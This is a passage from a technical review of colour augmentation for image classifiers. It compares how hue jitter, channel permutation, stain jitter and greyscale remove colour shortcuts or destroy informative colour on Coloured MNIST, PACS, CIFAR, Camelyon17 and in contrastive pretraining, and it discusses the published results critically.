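Translation had the lowest domain accuracy, at 50.0004%, followed by hue at 50.0006% and rotation at 50.0024%. Hue qualified because it was within translation's standard error of 0.0008 points. Rotation missed the cutoff by 0.0012 points, which is equivalent to less than one image out of the roughly 60,000 in the two training sets combined.

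Translation does not change colour. It may have scored so low because the domain classifier has to recognise the digit as well as its colour, and the fully connected network used here has no built-in tolerance for shifted digits. An augmentation can therefore pass this test by obscuring the shape, which the final classifier needs.

### Results on Coloured MNIST

Ilse and colleagues compared their choice with ordinary training and with two methods that use the difference between the training domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network if the best final layer for its features differs between domains, and risk extrapolation (REx) does so if the network's average error differs. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten random starts.

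| Method | Training sets | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| REx | 71.5 ± 1.0% | 68.7 ± 0.9% |
| Hue and translation | 72.1 ± 0.4% | 74.1 ± 0.9% |

The last score shows that the network can't have relied much on the colour shortcut. Since 90% of the test images are conflicting, it must have classified at least 71% of the conflicting images correctly, even if it got every aligned image right. The ordinary network can have got at most 19% of the conflicting images right.

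Changing the hue must account for most of the improvement, because translation leaves every digit's colour unchanged. A network trained with translation alone could still predict 85% of the training labels from colour. But Ilse and colleagues did not report results for hue changes alone, so translation may have contributed some of the final accuracy by helping the network recognise digits.

The comparison with IRM and REx is unequal in two ways. IRM and REx were tuned on images from the test domain, while the selection procedure used only the training domains. This favoured IRM and REx, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that such methods fail on the reversed test set without that tuning. But the selection procedure had an advantage too, because its list of augmentations already included a full hue rotation, which almost perfectly matches a shortcut made of red and green digits, while IRM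 and REx used no information that colour was the problem.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS is a collection of 9,991 images in four styles, with seven classes such as dog, guitar and house. It has no planted colour shortcut. The usual test is to train on three styles and measure accuracy on the fourth. Ilse and colleagues ran this test by fine-tuning AlexNet, an early convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Their procedure selected all four steps of colour jitter.

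The table includes the two strongest competing methods in the comparison, JigSaw and MetaReg. JigSaw trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images as well as classify them, and MetaReg learns a penalty on the weights that helps with unseen domains.

| Test style | Ordinary training | Colour jitter | JigSaw | MetaReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.3% | 70.5% | 67.6% | 69.8% |
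| Cartoons | 63.1% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Photographs | 87.7% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Sketches | 54.1% | 72.2% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Average | 67.1% | 74.9% | 73.4% | 72.6% |

More than half of the average gain over ordinary training comes from the sketches. With the sketches excluded, colour jitter averages 75.8%, behind JigSaw at 76.1% and MetaReg at 77.1%. Ilse and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sketches being black lines on white, with no useful information for a network that relies on colour.

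The contrast setting is another possible cause. It was 10, which allows factors from 0 to 11. At a factor of 5.5, the middle of that range, the orange pixel from earlier becomes (255, 100, 0) in an image with an average luma of 100. Most channel values that differ noticeably from the average end up at 0 or 255, so photographs become poster-like, with strong edges. Training on such pictures could help a network recognise line drawings even if it still used hue. Testing each step separately could distinguish these explanations, but the published results are for all four steps together.

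The domain classifier's results give little support to the idea that jitter hid the style. Its accuracy was between 96% and 97% under every augmentation, and horizontal flipping came within 0.1 points of being selected. The network could still recognise a cartoon or a painting from its lines and textures. Jitter may have helped by making particular colours unreliable for identifying the object, which domain accuracy does not measure.

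### Using every augmentation at once

Ilse and colleagues used the same ten augmentations to test whether a developer who does not know which one is right can safely apply them all.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Selected augmentations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On PACS, using all the augmentations together gave worse results than using none. The researchers suggest that some combinations destroy features that identify the object, as random rotation did on its own.

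On Coloured MNIST, the full set of augmentations still removed most of the shortcut but left the network nine points worse at the task. Flips are a plausible reason, because a mirrored 2 resembles a 5 and those digits have opposite preliminary labels. Confusing a rotated 6 with a 9 would not hurt accuracy, because the digits from 5 to 9 share a preliminary label.

### Channel permutation when colour is part of the label

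Mouli and Ribeiro tested their built-in invariances on MNIST. They coloured every digit pure red and used three kinds of transformation: quarter turns, vertical flips and channel permutations. In each task, the label was the digit plus whichever transformations mattered. When only colour mattered, for example, a label could be "green 3".

The training images varied only in the transformations that were part of the label. In the task with "green 3", they came in different colours but were always upright and unflipped. The test images varied in colour, rotation and flipping, so a network had to ignore changes it had never seen in training while still detecting the ones in the label.

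The table compares three networks on the two extreme tasks. The ordinary network has eight convolutional layers. The forced network is invariant to all three transformations by design. The selective network has a penalty on weights that lack these invariances, so it loses an invariance only if keeping it would noticeably lower accuracy on the training data.

| Label | Digits used | Ordinary | Forced | Selective |
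|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 3 and 4 | 49.5% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Digit only | all ten | 11.3% | 68.5% | 65.0% |
| Digit, rotation, flip and colour | 3 and 4 | 96.1% | 16.0% | 94.5% |
| Digit, rotation, flip and colour | all ten | 89.4% | 15.6% | 90.9% |

When only the digit mattered, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, and the forced network did far better. When all the transformations were part of the label, the ordinary network did better. Accuracy on all ten digits was lower in the first task partly because rotation makes some digits ambiguous, so Mouli and Ribeiro also tested 3 and 4 alone.

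The last two rows combine the loss of colour with the loss of orientation, but losing colour alone already limits the forced network's accuracy. The network adds the red, green and blue channels together, which makes red, green and blue digits identical. If the three colours are equally common, it can name the right one only a third of the time. When the label was both the digit and its colour, any colour-invariant network could therefore score at most about 33%, whereas the selective network scored 95.8% on 3 and 4 and 62.7% on all ten digits.

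Augmenting with channel permutation should fail in the same way, because it makes the best prediction the same for a red, green or blue 3.

In a fourth task, colour was the only irrelevant transformation. The training digits were all red, rotated and flipped in every way, and the test digits had their colour channels permuted. Without the penalty, the selective network scored 15.7% on the digits 3 and 4 and 4.2% on all ten digits. With the weakest penalty that Mouli and Ribeiro tried, it scored 96.3% and 87.2%. The low scores without the penalty are puzzling, because a uniform draw of channel orders would leave a third of the test digits red, and a network that classified those correctly would score at least about 30%. The test images may have contained fewer red digits than the description implies.

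This task tests how the network handles unfamiliar colours. It contains no colour shortcut, because colour was constant in training and so could not predict the label. The network failed because its filters had never received any input through the green and blue channels.

### Finding the shortcut automatically

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) tested a more recent method that doesn't require anyone to identify colour as the shortcut. A model is trained to compress each image into a short list of numbers, each meant to capture a separate property, such as colour or the slant of the digit. The method then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds random noise to it in proportion to that correlation. The classifier is trained to predict the right label from the noisy numbers and to give similar outputs with and without the noise. On Coloured MNIST,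 the number most strongly correlated with the label (a correlation of about 0.72) did control colour.

They varied how often colour matched the label in training and reversed the link at test time. The test accuracies were:

| Colour matches the label in training | Ordinary training | Method of Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
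| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The method lowers accuracy by about four points when there is no shortcut and prevents accuracy from collapsing when there is a strong one. The last row is the hardest case, because the training set contains no images that contradict the shortcut. Two other methods that Pal and colleagues tested, which give more weight to such images, also scored 0% there. Full hue rotation should not depend on these images, since it makes hue useless however strongly it was linked to the class, but Pal and colleagues did not include colour augmentation in the comparison.

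Their 71.5% is not directly comparable with the 74.1% of Ilse and colleagues, because Pal and colleagues used a different network and one training set instead of two. Ordinary training also scored ten points higher in their version. Colour augmentation assumes that colour is irrelevant, while the newer method assumes that the property most strongly correlated with the label is the shortcut. If colour were the best legitimate clue, as it is for telling lemons from limes, the newer method would add the most noise to it.

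The method also depends on separating colour from shape in the compressed list of numbers. When Pal and colleagues weakened the part of training that encourages this separation, test accuracy fell to about 10%. Adding equal noise to every number did not help.

### Testing each operation alone

None of these three studies trained a network with hue jitter alone or channel permutation alone on a planted colour shortcut. Ilse and colleagues came closest for hue jitter, and Mouli and Ribeiro's permutation results are for networks with built-in invariance. The comparison would need only Coloured MNIST and a separate network trained with each of hue jitter, translation and permutation. Repeating the hue jitter test at several settings would show whether real networks switch from colour to shape near a setting of 1/3, as calculated for an ideal classifier.

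## How well do they work on real photographs and medical images?

Researchers don't add the link between colour and label in real images themselves, so they don't know exactly how strong it is or how much of it is informative. They therefore measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the colours change, or how well it works on images from a new source.

### How much photograph classifiers rely on colour

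In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on several photograph collections in their original colours, then tested them on the original test images, on greyscale copies, and on copies with the channel order GBR, which rotates every hue back by 120°. The table gives accuracies for networks trained from random weights.

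| Dataset | Classes | Original | Grey | GBR | Kept in grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 18% |
| Birds | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (animals and objects) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% | 51% |
| Cats and dogs, by breed | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% | 70% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% | 91% |

How much the classifiers relied on colour depended heavily on the dataset. Singh and colleagues suggest that this reliance may grow with the number of classes, or that colour may matter more for natural objects than for manufactured ones, as it does when people recognise objects. The flower and bird results fit both ideas. Three other architectures showed a similar pattern, including one limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

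On every dataset, accuracy fell more with wrong colours (the GBR copies) than with no colour (the grey copies). This suggests that the new colours led the networks to wrong answers, although the GBR copies' pixel statistics also differed more from those of the originals.

Pretraining and colour augmentation both reduced the reliance. On the birds, the results were:

| Training | Original | Grey | GBR |
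|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Pretrained, then colour jitter | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Pretrained, then jitter and channel permutation, then original colours | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |

Colour jitter nearly doubled accuracy on the GBR images, but it was still less than half the accuracy on the originals. Singh and colleagues don't list their jitter strengths, so stronger jitter might have done better. Adding channel permutation raised GBR accuracy almost to the level on the originals, but GBR is one of the six channel orders that permutation produces in training. Greyscale images are a fairer test, and on those the network kept only 64% of its accuracy. The combination also lowered accuracy by six points on birds in their original colours, though it made almost no difference on flowers.

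The last row also gives some evidence that the effect of augmentation lasts. After the augmented stage, Singh and colleagues trained the network for 40 more passes on the original colours alone, and it still scored almost as well on GBR images. This is more encouraging than Park and colleagues' results with late texture shortcuts. A possible reason is that the bird network already classified most of its training images correctly, so it had less to gain from learning another cue than Park and colleagues' networks did.

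A year later, *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen) tested pretrained ImageNet classifiers on 49,101 photographs with 15 kinds of colour distortion. The table covers three of them. "Red hues" sets every hue to 0°, and "blue only" sets the red and green channels to zero. The EfficientNet was also trained on unlabelled photographs.

| Network | Original | Grey | Red hues | Blue only |
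|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 35.6% | 0.9% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.8% | 80.9% | 82.3% | 63.2% |

The more accurate networks also kept more of their accuracy when the images were grey. AlexNet kept 57%, ResNet 86% and EfficientNet 93%. The wrong answers often matched the new colour. The networks tended to label reddened photographs as pomegranates or red wine, and blue ones as jellyfish or night scenes. The blue-only test changes more than colour, though, because removing the red and green channels also removes any light and dark detail that only those channels contained.

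More recent greyscale tests by Burgert and colleagues and by Kihara and colleagues gave similar figures for ordinary networks, 92% and 85% respectively. ImageNet classifiers therefore use colour but can usually work without it, whereas a network trained from scratch on flowers or birds mostly can't.

### Background colour in the CIFAR test sets

Background colour is more likely than plumage to be a shortcut. Chiu, Chen and Ma measured its effect on ordinary photographs in *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2023). They sorted the 20,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by hand into eight groups: black, blue, green, grey, red, white, brown and other. They grouped each image by the colour that covered the most area around the object. If two colours covered about the same area, they chose the more distant one, such as the sky behind a can. Images with no dominant background colour went into "other".

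If a classifier ignores the background, its accuracy within a class should be about the same for every group. Chiu and colleagues measured the spread for each class with

σ = √( Σ n_g (s_g − s̄)² / (Σ n_g − 1) )

where s_g is the accuracy in group g, n_g is the number of images in that group and s̄ is the average accuracy weighted by group size. They then combined the classes by averaging σ² and taking the square root.

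They trained ResNet-18 networks with four common augmentations and one of their own. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutout blanks out part of an image, and AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of simple operations, some of which change colours. Their method, FlowAug, uses a generative network to separate an image's overall style from its local content, then alters the style. The spreads below are in percentage points, and the FlowAug row is for one of several versions.

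| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Spread | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 2.24 | 78.5% | 12.24 |
| Mixup | 96.0% | 2.17 | 77.9% | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.9% | 1.91 | 78.2% | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.2% | 1.91 | 78.9% | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.8% | 2.11 | 78.6% | 11.74 |
| FlowAug | 96.2% | 1.65 | 79.6% | 11.55 |

The common augmentations made little difference to the gaps. In CIFAR-10, the gaps were large for classes including aeroplanes, birds and deer, and pretraining on ImageNet did not remove them either.

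However, much of this spread would appear even if the background had no effect, because the groups are small. For a class with N test images, k groups and a true accuracy of p in every group, chance alone gives a spread of about

√( (k − 1) p (1 − p) / (N − 1) )

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has 100. With eight groups and no augmentation, the formula gives a chance figure of about 1.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 10.9 for CIFAR-100, not far below the measured 2.24 and 12.24. The chance figure falls as accuracy rises, to about 1.6 points at 96.2% on CIFAR-10, so a more accurate network looks fairer by this measure even if it relies on the background just as much.

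Chiu and colleagues interpret any remaining unevenness as reliance on background colour, but it could also arise because a brown deer is harder to see against brown undergrowth. Their comparison doesn't test colour jitter or channel permutation separately, so it can't show whether either would help.

### Stain colour in tissue slides

Tissue slides are a clearer case because their colour differences have a known cause. Pathologists usually stain a slice of tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact colours depend on each hospital's chemicals, procedures and scanner.

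The standard test is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. A classifier decides whether a small patch of a slide contains a tumour, and it is usually trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) that stain colour is spuriously correlated with the tumour label in the training hospitals.

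With only three training hospitals, stain colour can act as a proxy for almost anything else that differs between them. Most patients at two of the hospitals had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage, which is associated with different visible features of the tumour. A network can recognise the hospital from its stain and adjust its predictions accordingly. Adding slides from other hospitals would weaken this link, but adding more from the same three would not remove it.

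Gao and colleagues show in a linear model that ordinary training does badly on new hospitals when there are fewer training hospitals than features that vary between hospitals. Randomising only the misleading features reduces the number of training hospitals needed. Randomising every feature that varies is a mistake, because some, such as signs of the cancer's stage, are still useful at new hospitals.

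Stain colour jitter tries to randomise only the stain. It relies on a physical model of how dyes absorb light, which Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, writes as

I = I₀ exp(−W h)

where I is a pixel's red, green and blue values, I₀ is the light without tissue, h holds the amounts of the two stains, and W describes how strongly each stain absorbs each colour. The program solves this equation for h, changes the amounts at random and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

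Suppose one unit of a purple stain has absorption values of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 for red, green and blue. On a white background, it gives the RGB colour (133, 127, 191). Increasing the amount by 20% gives (117, 110, 180), a darker purple with almost the same hue. Bare glass stays white because it has no stain to increase. A full hue rotation could instead turn a stained nucleus green, a colour that haematoxylin would not produce in any hospital.

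Stain jitter is realistic, but *D-GAP* (2025), which proposes an augmentation meant for any kind of image, notes that it requires expert knowledge of staining chemistry and is hard to transfer to other datasets.

Gao and colleagues report that stain colour jitter raised the best accuracy on the unseen hospital from 75.3% to 90.5%. Hong tested two jitter strengths, and trained each network from random weights with five random starts:

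| Augmentation | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 ± 11.3% | 36.1 ± 9.4% |
| Light stain jitter | 80.4 ± 6.6% | 66.1 ± 10.3% |
| Strong stain jitter | 88.4 ± 7.3% | 76.1 ± 13.5% |
| Worst-case stain changes | 93.9 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 0.9% |
| Worst-case general changes | 56.4 ± 7.1% | 31.7 ± 14.9% |

"Worst-case stain changes" is Hong's own method. It searches for the stain change that most increases the network's error, rather than drawing one at random, and then trains the network on the result. To keep the changes realistic, Hong limits the search using 1,000 training images. These limits allow the colour direction of each stain to turn by up to 20° and its amount to change by up to 99%. The last row shows an older method that makes worst-case changes to hue, saturation, value, contrast and sharpness without reference to stains.

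Both strengths of stain jitter clearly beat training without augmentation, but the other comparisons are less certain. Strong jitter beat light jitter by eight points, with a standard error of about four, and Hong's method beat strong jitter by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about three. The evidence that Hong's method is more consistent between runs is more convincing, with a spread of 1.6 points compared with 7.3 for strong jitter.

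Hong also claims at least 95% confidence that each stain property of a new hospital will fall within the limits. The inequality behind this claim requires new images to come from the same distribution as the 1,000 used to set the limits, all of which came from the training hospitals. The guarantee therefore applies to new slides from those hospitals, but developers are worried about slides from other hospitals.

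### Ordinary colour jitter on medical images

Ordinary colour jitter can work as well as a specialised method on Camelyon17. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, compared it with many other augmentations, including their own, Colorist. Colorist gives each training image the colour statistics of another image from the training set. For each channel, it computes

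x′ = (x − μ_c) × σ_s / σ_c + μ_s

where μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of the channel in the image itself, and μ_s and σ_s are those in the other image. Unlike the hue step of colour jitter, this can tint white and grey areas, as a change of scanner might.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The first two tasks have two classes each, so guessing scores 0.50. The last column gives the average score across twelve medical datasets whose test images come from the same source as the training images.

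| Training | Camelyon17 | New stain and tissue | Same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Colour jitter | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Greyscale | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| AutoAugment | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Colorist | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

On Camelyon17, colour jitter scored 0.94 against a baseline of 0.63, slightly ahead of Colorist. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since another version of ordinary training, taken from a widely used test suite, scored 0.79 in the same comparison. The networks also trained on data from four hospitals instead of three, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Hong's. Even so, colour augmentation probably doesn't need to imitate stain chemistry to work on this dataset. General changes may have scored poorly in Hong's table more because of the worst-case search than because of the choice of colour space.

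Colour jitter helped less than Colorist when the stain changed completely. In the second task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of tissue on breast-cancer slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin. It was then tested on colorectal-cancer slides with an immunohistochemical stain, which uses antibodies to mark a particular protein. Jitter raised the score from 0.61 to 0.71, while Colorist raised it to 0.87. The organ changed as well as the stain, so colour can't explain all of the difficulty.

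Colorist's advantage here is surprising because it took colours only from the training set, which contained no slides with the new stain. Colorist must have made the network more tolerant of colour changes in general, and stronger jitter might do the same. Doerrich and colleagues ran the competing methods at their default settings, so the result shows only that the default jitter was insufficient.

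They say jitter lacks the variety needed for severe shifts, but their other results are mixed. On blood cells from a different microscope, jitter scored 0.50 and Colorist 0.44. On retinal photographs, jitter scored 0.19, below the baseline of 0.22. Colorist averaged 0.58 and jitter 0.55 across all eight columns of their results, but the difference shrinks to about 0.01 without the stain-and-tissue task.

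### The colour shortcut in contrastive pretraining

Colour can also be a shortcut when training uses no class labels. In contrastive pretraining, a network receives two random crops of each photograph in a batch and has to match each crop with its partner. SimCLR does this by minimising

ℓ = −log( exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) )

where z_i and z_j are the network's outputs for two crops of the same photograph, sim measures their similarity, τ controls how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar outputs, and the sum runs over every other crop in the batch. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 photographs, each crop has one right partner and 8,190 wrong ones.

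Two crops of a beach scene usually have similar proportions of blue and yellow, even if they show different things. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel values for several crops and found that the histograms were enough to tell photographs apart. A network trained to match crops of the same photograph could therefore rely on colour and learn little about objects. Relying on colour fails later, when the network's features have to group a black dog with a white one.

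Chen and colleagues conjectured this, and their experiments support it. Networks trained with a single type of alteration learned poor features, even though they could match the pairs almost perfectly. Adding colour jitter to random cropping gave much better features, presumably because the networks could no longer solve the task by matching colour counts.

They also varied the strength of the jitter in their standard recipe. For SimCLR, the table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the object's class from the frozen features. The supervised network learned from class labels as usual.

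| Colour strength | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger jitter raised SimCLR's accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered the supervised network's by 1.3. This makes sense because the supervised network never had to match crops. It had no crop-matching shortcut to lose, but jitter still made useful colours less reliable. Longer training would have recovered about half a point for the supervised network at the higher strengths. All four parts of the jitter changed strength together, so the table can't show how much of SimCLR's gain came from hue.

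SimCLR's features may still depend on colour after training with colour jitter. Zhuang (*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, 2023) trained SimCLR, two other contrastive methods and a supervised network on CIFAR-10. All three contrastive networks gave the same wrong answer for 384 test images, and the supervised network classified 265 of these correctly. One of them was a brown aeroplane that the contrastive networks mistook for a horse.

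For each of the 265 images, Zhuang found the four test images with the most similar features and measured how much their hues differed from the original's. The contrastive networks' neighbours were closer in hue, with an average difference of 27 to 29, compared with 33 for the supervised network. But the contrastive networks had already failed on these images, perhaps because of colour, so the result may not hold for typical images. The calculation also treats the hue circle as a straight line, so two almost identical reds on either side of 0° are counted as far apart.

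In another of Zhuang's tests, colour changes reduced accuracy less for the contrastive networks than for the supervised one. Jittering the test images lowered the contrastive networks' accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, against 2.2 for the supervised network, and greyscale lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4 points, against 5.4. The contrastive networks had an advantage because they had trained with both kinds of change. This result is compatible with the previous one, because a network can stay accurate under moderate colour changes and still place images of similar colour close together. SimCLR's jitter encourages this because much of the original hue can still be recovered.

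More recent work on contrastive learning still uses colour jitter. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained SimCLR on two small-image datasets with the same jitter and greyscale probabilities as in 2020. They also derived an upper limit on the error of a later classifier. Besides the contrastive error, the limit contains two distances between the network's features:

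- the distance from an altered image to the nearest altered version of another image in the same class
- the largest distance between two altered versions of the same image

Stronger jitter tends to reduce the first distance, since a red car and a blue car can end up the same colour, but it increases the second. The theory therefore predicts that moderate jitter works best. When Cui and colleagues varied how often jitter was applied, the setting with the smallest total distance also gave the highest accuracy.

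Their explanation of why colour changes reduce the first distance is weaker. Using a simplified model of pixels, they conclude that colour changes halve the limit on this distance for crops that show a single part of an object. But they get this figure by choosing a separate brightness factor for each pixel, although their model allows only one per channel for the whole image.

These experiments use a small network and a method from 2020, so they don't show whether today's large pretrained networks need colour jitter. The crop-matching argument applies only to methods that compare altered versions of the same image. A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture doesn't match crops, and it needs the colours of the visible parts to predict the missing parts.

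## What is lost when colour is informative?

Colour augmentation removes informative colour just as it removes a shortcut. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two flowers with the same shape, saturation and value, one red (hue 0°) and one yellow (60°), each on a plain grey background. A network trained on the original pictures can classify every flower correctly. With random hue rotation over the full colour circle, both flowers are equally likely to end up at any given hue, so the best prediction is 50% for each. Accuracy falls to chance on both the recoloured pictures and the originals.

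With narrower jitter, an ideal classifier's accuracy on the original colours changes abruptly:

- **Hue setting 0.1 (±36°):** Red flowers end up between −36° and 36°, and yellow ones between 24° and 96°. Plain red and plain yellow lie outside the overlap, so accuracy stays at 100%.
- **Hue setting 0.2 (±72°):** The ranges now overlap from −12° to 72°, which includes both plain red and plain yellow. Accuracy is 50%.

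In general, two hues d degrees apart become inseparable once the jitter reaches d degrees in each direction. Removing a red-green shortcut requires a hue setting of at least 1/3 (±120°), which also makes any two flowers up to 120° apart in hue indistinguishable by hue. A developer therefore can't use hue jitter to remove the shortcut and still separate red flowers from yellow ones by hue.

Channel permutation would preserve the difference between these two flowers, as it did for the red and yellow digits earlier, but it would make a red flower and a blue one impossible to tell apart by colour.

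Real flowers usually differ in more than hue, and the leaves around them can reveal how the augmentation rotated the colours. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on what other cues the images contain and whether the network learns to use them.

### The colour of the object and of its background

Recolouring only the object gives some idea of how much classifiers use informative colour. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) did this for models that answer written questions about images. In one test, the researchers changed the hue and saturation of only the flower or dog. In another, they turned only the background grey. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

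| Model | Images | Original | Grey background | Recoloured object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Flowers | 95.7% | 94.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dogs | 96.7% | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| InternVL3 | Flowers | 88.2% | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3 | Dogs | 93.1% | 91.5% | 83.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flowers | 66.8% | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dogs | 68.8% | 66.6% | 60.8% |

Recolouring the object lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points on flowers and 7 to 9 on dogs. Greying the background lowered it less in every case. The models therefore seem to use the colour of the flower itself, which is usually informative. However, the two tests aren't equally severe, since a wrong colour can cause more errors than a missing one. Both tests also changed colours only at test time, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained with colour jitter.

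*Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026), which uses generative models to create altered training images, gives a little evidence that preserving colour during training helps when colour is informative. The researchers guessed that colour was the most important feature for classifying flowers and designed a recipe by hand to preserve it. This recipe beat every one found by their automatic search, but it also included 3D rotation, so preserving colour may not explain the whole advantage.

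### Greyscale and jitter in pretraining

Zini and colleagues tested the parts of the standard recipe separately. They pretrained a ResNet-18 without labels on CIFAR-100, using SimSiam, a method that trains a network to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They then froze the network and trained two linear classifiers on its features, one for the CIFAR-100 classes and one for Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. All images were 32 pixels wide.

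| Colour augmentation in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Hue and saturation | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Brightness and contrast | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| All four jitter steps | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| All four jitter steps and random greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |

Compared with no colour augmentation, the full recipe raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points and lowered it on flowers by 6.5. Greyscale caused nearly all of both changes, since the four jitter steps alone scored within half a point of the baseline on each dataset. Zini and colleagues attribute a 12.75-point gain on flowers to removing colour augmentation, but that figure is the difference between the default recipe and their own alternative, Planckian jitter.

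Greyscale probably has such a large effect because it removes hue entirely, while default jitter often leaves the original hue partly recoverable. With SimCLR's greyscale probability of 0.2, at least one of the two versions of an image is grey in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of pairs, and the network has to match those pairs without using hue.

Adding hue and saturation jitter to brightness and contrast jitter also lowered flower accuracy by five points, but it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by ten. Some of the other differences are hard to explain. For example, each half of the jitter lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about ten points on its own, but the two halves together did not. Zini and colleagues give one score for each recipe, with no measure of variation between runs, and they did not test greyscale without jitter. With the full recipe, flower accuracy also varied widely by pretraining method, from 30.0%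 for SimSiam to 49.5% for VICReg, another method that learns without labels.

As expected, default jitter left far fewer colour-selective neurons in the last layer than the other recipes did, and colour sensitivity rose significantly when Zini and colleagues removed the greyscale step.

But greyscale did not always make flowers harder to classify. In a second experiment, they pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 200 classes from ImageNet, with images 64 pixels wide:

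| Colour augmentation | Flowers | Birds | Vegetables and fruit | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 18.8% | 24.1% | 35.8% |
| Jitter without greyscale | 40.4% | 21.9% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Jitter and greyscale | 46.3% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 26.0% |

Here greyscale raised accuracy on flowers by six points and lowered it on the other three datasets by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Flower accuracy was nearly nine points higher with the full recipe than with no colour augmentation, the opposite of the result at 32 pixels. The pretraining images were different as well as their size, so size alone may not explain the reversal. Accuracy on a new dataset depends on the overall quality of the features, and better shape and texture features can outweigh a loss of colour.

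### Why shape may be enough at high resolution

With 224-pixel images and a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, the default recipe scored 93.2% on flowers. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture distinguish the flowers well at this size, so colour adds little. Petal edges and veins visible at 224 pixels mostly disappear at 32, while the overall colour remains.

They tested this by shrinking the test images and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail but keeps most of the colour. They did not retrain the classifier. The default network's accuracy on flowers was:

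| Images shrunk to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not shrunk (224 pixels) | 91.9% |
| 128 pixels | 91.4% |
| 64 pixels | 49.2% |
| 32 pixels | 7.7% |

The network clearly needed the fine detail. Blurred images were also unfamiliar to the classifier, which probably made the drop larger. But unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop, because a network trained with Planckian jitter, which preserved more of its colour information, still scored 70.1% at 64 pixels.

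The earlier greyscale tests also suggest that shape can be enough to classify most of these flowers, even though a network trained in the ordinary way may rely heavily on colour. The network pretrained with default jitter lost little accuracy on grey flowers, while Singh and colleagues' network, trained from random weights, lost most of its accuracy. A large drop in greyscale therefore shows that a network has learned to rely on colour, but the images may contain much more information that it has not learned to use.

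These results don't rule out that colour augmentation lowers accuracy at high resolution. Zini and colleagues' comparison at 224 pixels doesn't include a network trained without colour augmentation, and a network could average 93.2% over 102 classes while still confusing a few pairs that can be told apart only by colour.

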